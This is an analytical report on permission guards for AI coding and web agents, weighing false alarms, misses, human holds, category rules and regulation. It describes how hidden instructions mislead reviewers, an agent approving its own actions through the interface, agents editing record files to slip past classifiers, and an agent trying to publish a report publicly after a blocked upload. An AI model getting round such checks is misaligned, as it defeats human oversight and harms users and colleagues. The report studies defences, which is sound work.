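Anthropic paid for a direct comparison using hidden instructions. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. About 42 of the 720 attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 137 when the model ran with full access, which suggests that Auto-review stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the latest Claude models resisted nearly every attack without any guard, so this result is little evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works.

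OpenAI has changed the reviewer since publishing its recall figures in April. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, quotes a 13 July release note in which OpenAI reported restoring the previous review policy after a prompt change made the reviewer worse. Anthropic notes that another version came out around the end of July. The April figures are for an older version that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and may not hold for the current one.

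Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. At the illustration's denial rate of about 1%, ten in 50 would be twenty times the usual number, so reaching the limit is a sign that something is wrong. When a reviewer times out instead of denying an action, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't mean the action was unsafe.

The user can approve one denied action for one retry, which goes back to the reviewer with a note of the approval. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action. Anthropic has a similar category of *hard denies*, which includes sending code or secrets to outsiders. To send them anyway, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

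### What a false alarm costs

Even a 0.4% false alarm rate matters in an overnight run, which may make hundreds of calls. In 500 calls that the guard ought to allow, it would wrongly block two on average, and at least one in 87% of such runs if the errors were independent. If each false alarm ended the run, few long runs would finish. If each one waited for a person, most runs would still be waiting in the morning. The main argument for deny-and-continue is that when the agent can find another way, the same errors lead to only two retries on average.

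It can be put in terms of B, the cost of blocking an action that the user wanted. Let c be the cost of a retry, r the probability that the agent finds an acceptable alternative, and F the further cost if it doesn't. Then:

B = c + (1 − r)F

In OpenAI's illustration, r is 4/7. Suppose a retry costs 0.2. If the user is around, an agent that finds no alternative can ask them, which costs about as much as a hold, so F = H = 2. Then B ≈ 1.1, and blocking costs less than holding however likely the action is to be harmless, because the user is interrupted only after the agent has failed to find another way.

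If failure means losing the task, so that F = 10, B rises to about 4.5. With M still at 100 and a reviewer available at a loss of 2, holding becomes the best choice whenever the probability of harm is between 0.02 and about 0.55. Holds would stop being worthwhile only if the agent recovered from roughly 82% of false alarms or more. An unattended run with no colleague on call is worse still, because a block may lose the task and a hold may last all night.

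The argument therefore depends heavily on r, and nobody has published a figure for false alarms alone. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, but this includes denials of actions that were dangerous. Recovery from false alarms could be more common, because legitimate goals can often be reached in several ways, or less common, because the blocked action may have been the sensible one.

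The best outside evidence comes from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a guard called Caper. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a language model a summary of the effects, and undoes the command if the model blocks it. The agent then gets the reason and can try again. In 102 test tasks, the user asked for something ordinary, but the tool the agent had to run also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. The agent completed 17.6% of these tasks safely without a guard and 60.8% with Caper.

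In one task, the agent tried to run a deployment tool that would have replaced the project's source code with a comment. After the command was blocked, the agent read the deployment script and copied the files itself. In another, a command for updating a database would also have dropped three tables. After that block, the agent made a backup and ran only the update. Holding the commands would also have let the user stop them, but the agent finished both tasks without the user's help.

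However, an agent can recover this way only if the guard blocks the harmful command. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, with other companies' models as the agent and the classifier. It let most of the harmful commands through, and only 7.8% of tasks ended in safe completion.

Anthropic's tuning also suggests that false alarms do meaningful harm, since otherwise it could have used the filter alone and kept the lower miss rate. If ten in every 10,000 calls overreach, adding the reasoning stage avoids about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more overreaching action. That is worthwhile only if each extra miss does less harm than about 780 false alarms, which take six and a half hours at 30 seconds per retry. Many overreaching actions do less damage than that delay, but losing a production database does more.

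The second stage also lets an agent run longer before it reaches the limit of twenty blocks and the user has to go back to approving actions by hand. With an 8.5% false alarm rate, an agent would reach that limit after about 235 ordinary calls. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000.

### When there is no other way

Sometimes the action is the task itself. If a user asks an agent to restart a production service or send a particular email, no safer action would do the same job. A wrongly blocked agent can retry, but only by requesting the same action again, so in the formula r is close to zero and the user bears the whole of F.

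Another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how incomplete recovery can be. They used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of reasonable-looking requests that cause harm if carried out carelessly. Without a guard, the agent completed 57.4% of tasks safely. With each of five guards that gave reasons for their blocks, safe completion fell, to between 44.7% and 53.1%. Caper cut harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share of tasks in which the agent declined or paused to ask rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. The reduction in harm may justify the extra refusals and pauses.

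With auto mode, 14.8% of the SABER tasks had harmful outcomes and 44.0% were completed safely. These runs also used other companies' models, but their set-up differed from that of the unguarded runs, so the gap between the unguarded 19.7% and auto mode's 14.8% is only a rough guide to auto mode's effect.

A second danger is that a blocked agent finds another way that is just as bad. In an example from Anthropic's own staff, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that attempt and asked the user what to do. An agent could make the same kind of substitution after a block. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their agents not to pursue a blocked result by indirect means, and OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer. Still, the guard may wrongly allow the new action or not check it at all.

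### When only the user knows

Deny-and-continue is also less useful when the missing fact is whether the user consents. But if a blocked agent deletes only the local branches, the user loses little and can still tell it to delete the ones on the server. The classifier receives the user's messages, so that reply counts as authorization for the next attempt.

But retrying can't tell the agent what the user meant, so it has to ask or do less than the request might have covered. In OpenAI's illustration it asked in three cases out of seven, so a system that decides automatically still puts questions to people. The difference from human review is that the agent chooses when to ask, after the guard has refused. This avoids interrupting the user when a smaller job is good enough, but the user may also get less than they wanted without being offered the choice, unless the agent reports clearly what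 it left out.

Misses are a more serious problem than false alarms. The recovery argument applies only to false alarms, because a wrongly allowed action has already run. Auto mode's misses mostly came from misjudging consent, for instance by treating permission for one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

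### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this kind of request. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts in four families: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Within each family, prompts vary in how specific the instruction is, how many things it could cover, and how much is at stake. One prompt might be an instruction to cancel a named job, and another a remark that the stale jobs in a certain range "could use attention".

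For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised, based on details like the ticket number and owner. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each one with the list of authorised targets, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

| | Unauthorised actions that ran | Authorised actions that the guard blocked |
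|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits, which it doesn't check | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The tiers leave a gap for file edits. In the test environments, the records of jobs and stored files were themselves ordinary files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the record instead, and auto mode allowed the edit as routine coding. The classifier blocked an unauthorised command to cancel a job, for instance, but an edit removing the same job would have run unchecked. Many real projects don't keep such records in the project folder, but teams that manage their servers through configuration files do.

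That explanation doesn't apply to the branch family, where the agent used only Git commands and the classifier checked them all. The classifier still allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised deletions. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that auto mode would block the deletion in its own "clean up old branches" incident. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to how sweeping a command is. It would block a command that deletes many branches from a server but treat deleting a single named branch as routine, even if the branch belongs to a colleague. To recognise that the branch was a colleague's, the classifier would have needed ownership information that it didn't receive.

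These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, which is much harder than ordinary work. They also tested one agent model, ran each prompt once, and used the version of auto mode available in April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context. The 81% miss rate is surely far higher than the rate in everyday use, but it is more informative about ambiguous requests, which are the ones people propose to hold.

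Auto mode barely changed the number of tasks the agent completed safely, which rose from 38 of 128 with no permission checks to 42. All of the net gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19. But the guard blocked only one unauthorised restart in those tasks, so part of the rise may be chance. It also blocked 13 authorised restarts, which the agent then resubmitted one at a time, producing more false alarms.

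The guard was stricter when the stakes were higher, but not much more accurate. When a prompt concerned a production system or a shared server instead of a low-impact one, false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing. That would turn the 16 false alarms on high-stakes prompts into questions that the user could answer easily. But it wouldn't stop the 56 unauthorised actions that the guard allowed on the same prompts, because a guard holds an action only when it detects a problem.

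### Where the makers still want a person

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every request carefully. It advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and repeated that advice when it made auto mode the default.

OpenAI is similarly cautious. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a reviewer ever to offer firm guarantees. They also warn that it doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

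Some of the users Vorwerck interviewed review certain kinds of action themselves, however confident the classifier might be about them. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks every call when he works on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Zhou uses auto mode for all the code he writes, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out.

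## The case for requiring a person's approval for certain actions

The engineers at Gusto, Garner Health and Nuro chose which actions to review by type, whether or not the classifier's result was uncertain. On the third view, they are right, because some actions need a person's decision even when the classifier rates them as almost certainly fine.

When an operator requires a person's approval for a category of actions, the automatic guard can no longer allow those actions itself. It can still block the ones it detects as harmful, so the person reviews only those that would otherwise have run.

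### Why a confident guard may not be enough

Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records. Suppose that for such a deletion M (the cost of running a harmful action) is 100,000, while a hold still costs 2. The guard should then allow a deletion only when the probability of harm is below 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. A guard may well report a probability that low, but its operator would struggle to check it. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a system that makes no errors in n independent tests could still have a true error rate of about 3/n. The operator would therefore need about 150,000 allowed deletions, none of them harmful, to show that the true rate of harm is below 1 in 50,000.

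A fixed rule doesn't need that number, and it is harder to manipulate than a model's judgment. A model that reads the same web pages as the agent may come across hidden text that makes a payment look routine. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* therefore recommends setting the level of risk with deterministic rules, which can take a model's opinion as an optional input but must re-check it. Its baseline is to let agents read data freely, have one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and apply stricter approval to payments, data deletions and messages to outsiders.

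Asking the user for approval does little to protect other people if the user discounts their interests. A user who wants a tidy repository, for example, may give little weight to what a colleague would lose. A rule that requires approval for certain kinds of actions is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies who must approve them.

Even if an automatic guard made fewer mistakes than any person, someone would still need to be answerable for an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports a November 2026 speech in which Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, asked who is responsible when an agent goes beyond its instructions. The question is hard partly because the model's developer, the company that deploys it, outside vendors and the user may all have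 shaped the action. A recorded approval ties the decision to one of them. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, provided the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

A person can be accountable for an agent without approving each action. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, reports Menon's view that nobody can delegate ownership of the outcome, but that banks should set limits on agents instead of approving every trade. Menon compares the agent with a seasoned portfolio manager, who also works within boundaries. Accountability is a reason to have a named owner and a good record. It is a reason to require approval in advance only where the owner needs the chance to refuse and knows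 enough to use it. If reviewers can't understand what they approve, requiring their approval does little more than provide someone to blame.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) begins by sorting AI systems into five levels, each giving people less control than the one before. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a person wrote, and at the third it chooses a tool's arguments. At the fourth, a multi-step agent decides which of the available functions to run, when to run them and whether to continue. At the fifth, the model writes new code and runs it.

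Mitchell and colleagues then consider how greater autonomy affects a range of values. Some effects are mixed, since a more autonomous agent can help its user more but may also take over someone's job. Other risks only grow with autonomy. An inaccurate model in a simple system picks the wrong tool, but in a multi-step agent one error leads to others. The authors worry most about safety, because safety failures can kill people and lead to breaches of privacy and security. They also deny that agency has a benefit of its own to weigh against these risks, since AI agents aren't known to have the beliefs and desires that philosophers usually associate with acting for reasons.

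"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. The paper argues that nobody should develop them, because complete freedom to create and run code could let a system override human control. It finds that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and on how people are involved.

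Mitchell and colleagues argue against removing every constraint, but their argument doesn't settle which ones to keep. A coding agent that writes and runs its own scripts seems to be at the top level of autonomy, yet a sandbox and a list of commands that need approval are both predefined constraints. Someone could accept everything Mitchell and colleagues claim and still prefer OpenAI's Auto-review. An opponent could also agree that risk rises with autonomy but think the benefits rise faster. Still, their argument accounts for a loss that error rates don't measure. If a second model answers every request in the user's place, the user has given up control over those decisions, even if the second model decides well.

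### What laws and regulators require

European law more often requires that people be able to intervene than that they approve each action. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used for screening job applicants, scoring credit or running critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system may act without their approval until they intervene.

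The article makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows departures from this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists human oversight among the duties the law postponed. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in a product.

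Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law, comes closer to requiring a person's decision in advance. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is a standard example. Unless an exception applies, a person must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect. European data protection authorities state in their guidelines that this person must have the authority and competence to change the result, so routine approval is not enough.

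However, the exceptions are broad. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, a human has to intervene only after the decision, and only if the person asks. The person can also give their point of view and contest the decision.

Neither article would normally apply to an agent that deletes branches from a server, because tidying a repository is neither a high-risk use under the AI Act nor a decision about anyone's rights. The same is true of many of the actions that worry developers most, including erasing a production database.

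Singapore's financial rules address agents more directly but leave more decisions to the institution. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover AI agents. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* says institutions should apply controls in proportion to the risk, including human oversight, testing and monitoring. It reports no general rule that a person must approve an agent's actions in advance. The guidelines take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

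An earlier MAS paper does put a check before every action, through a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), introduced in July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that before any action is executed, the agent should declare it and the institution's system should authorise and assess it. Software can do much of this, and Fintech News Singapore says the framework can trigger human review. Baker McKenzie also notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so a bank would not break any rule by ignoring it.

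The closest match to approval by category is Singapore's general framework for AI agents. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, recommends checkpoints that require human approval before significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the human oversight still works. The framework is voluntary. MDDI (2026), the digital ministry's reply to a parliamentary question about when it might become enforceable, describes it as guidance.

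### Sorting actions in advance

To follow advice like IMDA's, a developer has to decide which actions are irreversible. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files while the user watches or works on something else.

The developer gives every type of action one of three labels:

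- *always irreversible*, such as uploading a file: the user must approve it
- *never irreversible*, such as scrolling a page: it runs at once
- *maybe irreversible*, such as clicking a button: a language model decides whether the user must approve it

A click needs the middle label because it can do anything from opening a menu to buying a plane ticket. The model therefore judges only actions whose type doesn't show whether they need approval. It can't approve an upload, however confident it is, because it never judges uploads. It also can't refuse a click outright, because it can only run the action or ask a person.

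Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates, excessive requests for account permissions, and web pages with instructions aimed at the agent. None succeeded against the default configuration. But that configuration also required approval of the agent's plan, ran the agent's tools in isolated containers, and gave it a browser with none of the user's logins. The attacks tested all these defences together, so the result doesn't show the action guard's own miss rate.

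In tests of a development version of Magentic-UI with the defences switched off, hidden instructions caused the agent to leak private keys and search email for one-time login codes. In one case the agent logged in to Magentic-UI's own web interface to approve its own actions. An approval rule therefore works only if the agent can't reach the approval controls.

Twelve people used the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. Six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, which they saw as low risk. Two thought the number of approvals was about right, and two others preferred more than were strictly needed. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Four asked for a third option besides yes and no, so that they could change the plan when a request appeared. Because the study had so few participants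 and such low-stakes tasks, it is better evidence about which requests annoy users than about whether their approvals prevent harm.

In another experiment, a language model played the user. When this simulated user had extra information about each task, the agent completed 51.9% of tasks instead of 30.3%, while asking for help in only 10% of them. This supports asking people for facts they have, but the experiment didn't test whether people make good decisions about risky actions.

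### What a category rule catches and misses

The usual objection to fixed categories is that they stop harmless actions, such as adding an item to a cart, and let through dangerous ones that aren't on the list. The request to "clean up old branches" illustrates both problems.

Suppose an operator requires approval for any command that deletes a branch from the shared server. The agent's command is then held even if the classifier judges that the user consented to it. In AmPermBench, this rule would have held all 17 of the unauthorised branch deletions that auto mode allowed, along with every authorised one. In everyday use, it would make an agent wait for approval to delete a branch that the agent had created an hour earlier and whose work the team had already merged.

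The rule also has to recognise a deletion. If it checks only for the delete option of Git's push command, it misses a push of an empty reference to the branch, which also deletes the branch, and a deletion that a program makes through the hosting service without using Git. It also misses a forced push, which can discard a colleague's commits while leaving the branch in place. Similarly, a rule about commands that cancel jobs would have missed the AmPermBench runs in which the agent edited the job records instead.

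Operators can close many of these gaps by enforcing the rule on the system that carries out the action. A Git server can refuse every push that would delete a branch or overwrite its history, however the agent wrote the command. If the agent also has no other access to the server, it can only submit a list of branches for someone with the right credentials to delete. This also prevents the agent from approving its own request.

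No list of actions that require approval will cover everything. A rule for payments, deletions and emails wouldn't have caught the agent at Anthropic that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. This is a decisive objection to using a list alone, but a much weaker one to combining a short list with a guard that checks everything else. The guard would check those other actions even without the list, so adding the list causes no new misses. The remaining objection is the number of harmless actions the list holds for approval.

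The number of approval requests depends mostly on how common the category of action is. A team that deletes server branches twice a week can easily review each deletion, but AWS's advice to have a person approve even low-risk changes could mean hundreds of requests a day for a coding agent. For routine operations, AWS suggests standing approvals, each limited to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource. For example, a user might let the agent delete branches whose names begin with "agent-" in one repository. AWS warns against approving a whole type of operation without such limits, which would remove human oversight from every operation of that type. Some tools also let users write their own rules for which actions the agent may take, must ask about or must never take.

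### Undo, delay and limits

An operator can sometimes make an agent's mistakes reversible instead of asking a person to prevent them. For example, the agent could rename old branches and move them to an archive, and the server could delete them after 30 days.

How far undo can replace approval depends on whether anyone notices the mistake in time. Suppose the loss from a wrong deletion is 5 if someone restores the branch and 100 if nobody does. If people catch 90% of wrong deletions in time, the expected loss from each one falls from 100 to 14.5. With the loss from a hold still at 2, the guard can then allow deletions with a probability of harm up to about 0.14 instead of 0.02, which would free many routine deletions from review. But at the 0.3 probability assumed earlier for the ambiguous request, allowing the deletion still has an expected loss of about 4.4, so a hold remains better. People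 would have to catch more than 98% of wrong deletions before undo could replace approval for that request. A colleague who is away for six weeks would miss the 30-day period for restoring the branch.

With delayed execution, the agent schedules the deletion for ten the next morning, notifies the people affected and carries on with the rest of its work. This avoids the idle night that makes holds unattractive, as long as no later step depends on the deletion. If nobody responds in time, a held action normally doesn't run, whereas a delayed one does. Delay therefore suits cases where the people who would object are likely to see the notice.

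Limits reduce the size of a possible loss without changing its probability. They suit payments, because software can add up money. An agent limited to $50 per payment and $200 a day can lose at most $200 in a day. Without the daily limit, it could make a hundred small payments. MAS is planning trials along these lines, in which companies would set mandates for agents that move their money, and banks would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction. A cap on branch deletions is less useful, since a single branch may contain the only copy of someone's work. Tan reports that Menon would deny agents any standing access in cases where damage can't be undone.

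Messages to other people are the hardest actions to make safe without approval. If an agent emails a customer a confidential price list, nobody can undo the disclosure, and a cap on the number of emails doesn't prevent it. A delay helps only if someone reads the message before it goes out, and in that case the user might as well require that person's approval.

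## Can a guard tell which actions are uncertain?

Holding only uncertain actions depends on an estimate of how likely each action is to be harmful, whereas a rule that holds every payment needs no such estimate. If a guard is confident about an action and wrong, it allows or blocks the action without giving a reviewer the chance to correct the mistake.

### Confidence and accuracy

A guard's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the guard is right, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To choose which actions to hold, a guard also has to be less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its correct ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system that always reports its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

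*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well eight language models judge their own accuracy. In tasks built from records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. In 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case, the model escalated as if it were more accurate than it was. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy were up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high for particular types of case, even though its average estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%.

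The accuracy above which a model tended to act rather than escalate also varied widely. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a small model to apply Chow's rule, weighing the harm of an error against the burden of escalating. When the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, the model's decisions were almost perfect, even on a task left out of its training. Without that figure, the model generated its own estimate, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. This suggests that the rule is easy to learn but getting an accurate probability is hard. The models in these tests were predicting people's choices, so the exact figures may not apply to guards, which judge agents' actions.

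### A guard trained to ask

Chen and colleagues trained a guard, Safety Sentry, to recognise which actions it should ask about. It labels each proposed action *execute*, *ask* or *refuse*. Their scheme has patterns for each label. The four for *execute* are reading data, making a small contained change, acting on a target that an earlier step has narrowed down, and making a routine reversible edit such as a rename.

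The researchers built a set of 9,203 records, each containing a proposed action, the user's task, the agent's earlier steps and sometimes a profile of the user. About half, 4,575, came from eight live services that they ran themselves, including code hosting, team chat, medical records and a password manager. An AI agent carried out tasks on the real software, so these records include the services' actual responses. The researchers adapted the other 4,628 from five public benchmarks. They kept a ninth live service, the email system Mailu, for a later test.

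Two language models labelled every record independently. The researchers settled the disagreements and checked all 1,436 records in the test set, where they report 92% human agreement with the labels. They used the remaining 7,767 records to train a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The guard gives each of the three labels a probability. If "refuse" has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

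q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The guard lets the action run if q is at least a threshold, τ, and asks the user otherwise. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.2 for refuse. Then q is 0.625, so the guard asks if τ is 0.68 and lets the action run if τ is 0.5. With a higher τ, the guard asks more often and lets fewer actions run when it should have asked.

This rule ignores the probability of "refuse" unless it is the highest of the three. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, q is 0.86 and the action runs, despite a 30% chance that it should be refused. With the earlier values (M = 100, B = 10, H = 2), the guard should hold any action with a probability of harm between 0.02 and 0.8. An operator worried about rare disasters would therefore want a separate limit on the probability of "refuse".

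Chen and colleagues compared Safety Sentry, with τ at 0.68, against 18 other models. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of these on both the main test and the unseen email service:

| | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main test set** | | | |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Asked when the label was "execute" | 5.1% | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Executed when the label was "ask" | 5.0% | 14.8% | 27.5% |
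| **Unseen email service** | | | |
| Accuracy | 85.4% | 80.8% | 76.3% |
| Asked when the label was "execute" | 16.5% | 11.5% | 30.9% |
| Executed when the label was "ask" | 7.7% | 20.5% | 7.7% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the researchers' own scheme, while the other models had no training for the task. Before this training, the same small model scored only 52.0%. A general model could judge risk just as well and still lose points for disagreeing with the scheme, for example about whether an agent should ask before disabling one account.

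On the unseen email service, Safety Sentry's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to 4.5, or nine of 198 records. The labelling scheme was the same, so much of the 18-point lead probably came from familiarity with the other services and their tasks. Safety Sentry also asked needless questions three times as often on the email service.

The guard's rate of failing to ask is less stable than the table suggests. In two further training runs, it executed about 16% of the actions labelled "ask", three times the rate in the table, though overall accuracy fell by only two or three points. An operator who checked only accuracy could miss a large change in the error that holds are meant to prevent.

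Doubtful actions are also far more common in the test set, where about a third of the records are labeled "ask", than in ordinary work. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 actions warrant a question and the other 9,900 are fine. At the main test's error rates, Safety Sentry would let five of the 100 run and ask about 500 of the fine ones, so roughly five in six of its questions would be needless. Ordinary actions are often easier to judge than test cases, which would reduce the number of needless questions. But at its error rate on the unseen service, it would ask about 1,600 needless questions.

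The results on user profiles are more encouraging. The researchers tested pairs of records that were identical except that one included a user profile, which changed the correct label. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the profile to 56.5% with it, while Safety Sentry's fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%. A guard can therefore learn to apply what a user has said about consent. It does less well when that information is contradictory or out of date. In a separate test with such profiles, Safety Sentry allowed 12% of the actions it should have asked about, compared with about 6% with the original profiles.

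Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds to check each step, on top of the agent's 3.75 seconds. That adds about 13 minutes to a 500-step run, even if it generates no questions for the user. Llama Guard 3, an older guard that only labels actions safe or unsafe, took 0.15 seconds. Safety Sentry takes longer partly because it also generates a reason for each verdict and sometimes a question for the user.

### Confident mistakes

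A developer can have an ordinary classifier report its confidence and send low-confidence cases to a person, instead of training a guard to ask. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with a language model that sorts tools by what they do, such as deleting things or spending money. The model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and the system then applies the user's rule for that type of action.

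Yan used 120 tools that three people had labelled, and simulated a rule forbidding the agent from taking a given type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule covered and needlessly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan sent cases with confidence below 0.6 to the user, the share of covered tools that could run without review fell only to 11%, while needless stops rose to 7%. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the threshold, so the classifier's confidence was too high to trigger a review for most of its mistakes.

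Repeating the classification may reveal some uncertainty that a confidence score doesn't show. Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools and ten clear ones. It gave five of the difficult tools different action labels in different runs, but its labels for the clear tools never changed. A guard could hold any action that it labels differently across runs. But this would multiply the time and computation each check needs, and it wouldn't catch an error that the model makes every time.

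*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a guard that passes difficult actions through layers: fixed rules, then pattern-matching and a trained classifier, then a language model, and finally a person. The classifier blocks an action when it is at least 85% confident of an attack, and passes less confident cases to the language model. When the classifier was active for every type of action, it blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, all with a reported confidence of 1.00, so no confidence threshold would have sent them to a person. Fokou had trained the classifier to spot hostile instructions in text, and it mistook ordinary emails and file contents for attacks. By default, the system skips the classifier for the types of action that cause this problem.

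Fokou also wrote 12 cases, including database migrations and sensitive messages, that were intended to reach the final layer, human review. Only four did, and the test program simulated the reviewer's answers. The earlier layers settled the other eight, which Fokou considers correct because human review is the last resort. But only five of the 12 were attacks, so at least three of those eight were legitimate. Any legitimate cases that the earlier layers blocked were false alarms that a hold could have prevented.

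The language model in Fokou's guard receives the proposed action but not the user's request or the conversation. This makes the model harder to manipulate, but it also means the model can't determine whether a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" wanted the server's branches deleted. Three attacks got past the guard in its default configuration, each because the language model misjudged an ambiguous action.

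A separate model could instead look for the guard's mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested this on 13 datasets of harmful requests, hostile instructions and harmless text. GPT-5.4 predicted whether each of three smaller guards had judged a text correctly. The weakest guard was right 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4's predictions about that guard were right 84% of the time.

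Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better judge than the guard, rather than from recognising uncertainty. When a guard can output only "safe" or "unsafe", predicting that its verdict is wrong is the same as predicting the opposite verdict. If GPT-5.4 is the better judge, it could simply replace the guard.

Faulkner and colleagues also ranked the guards' decisions by how likely they were to be correct. With the best rankings, an operator who accepted a 15% error rate could rely on only 37.5% to 52.0% of the decisions and would have to review the rest. A stronger guard should leave less to review. These results are on text and may not carry over to agents' actions.

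Turan's experiment shows how a few confident mistakes can spoil an otherwise useful ranking. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear actions among the 125, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. The guard allowed actions that scored below a cut-off and sent the others to a person. For each cut-off, Turan measured *coverage*, the share of actions the guard allowed, and *risk*, the share of allowed actions that were dangerous.

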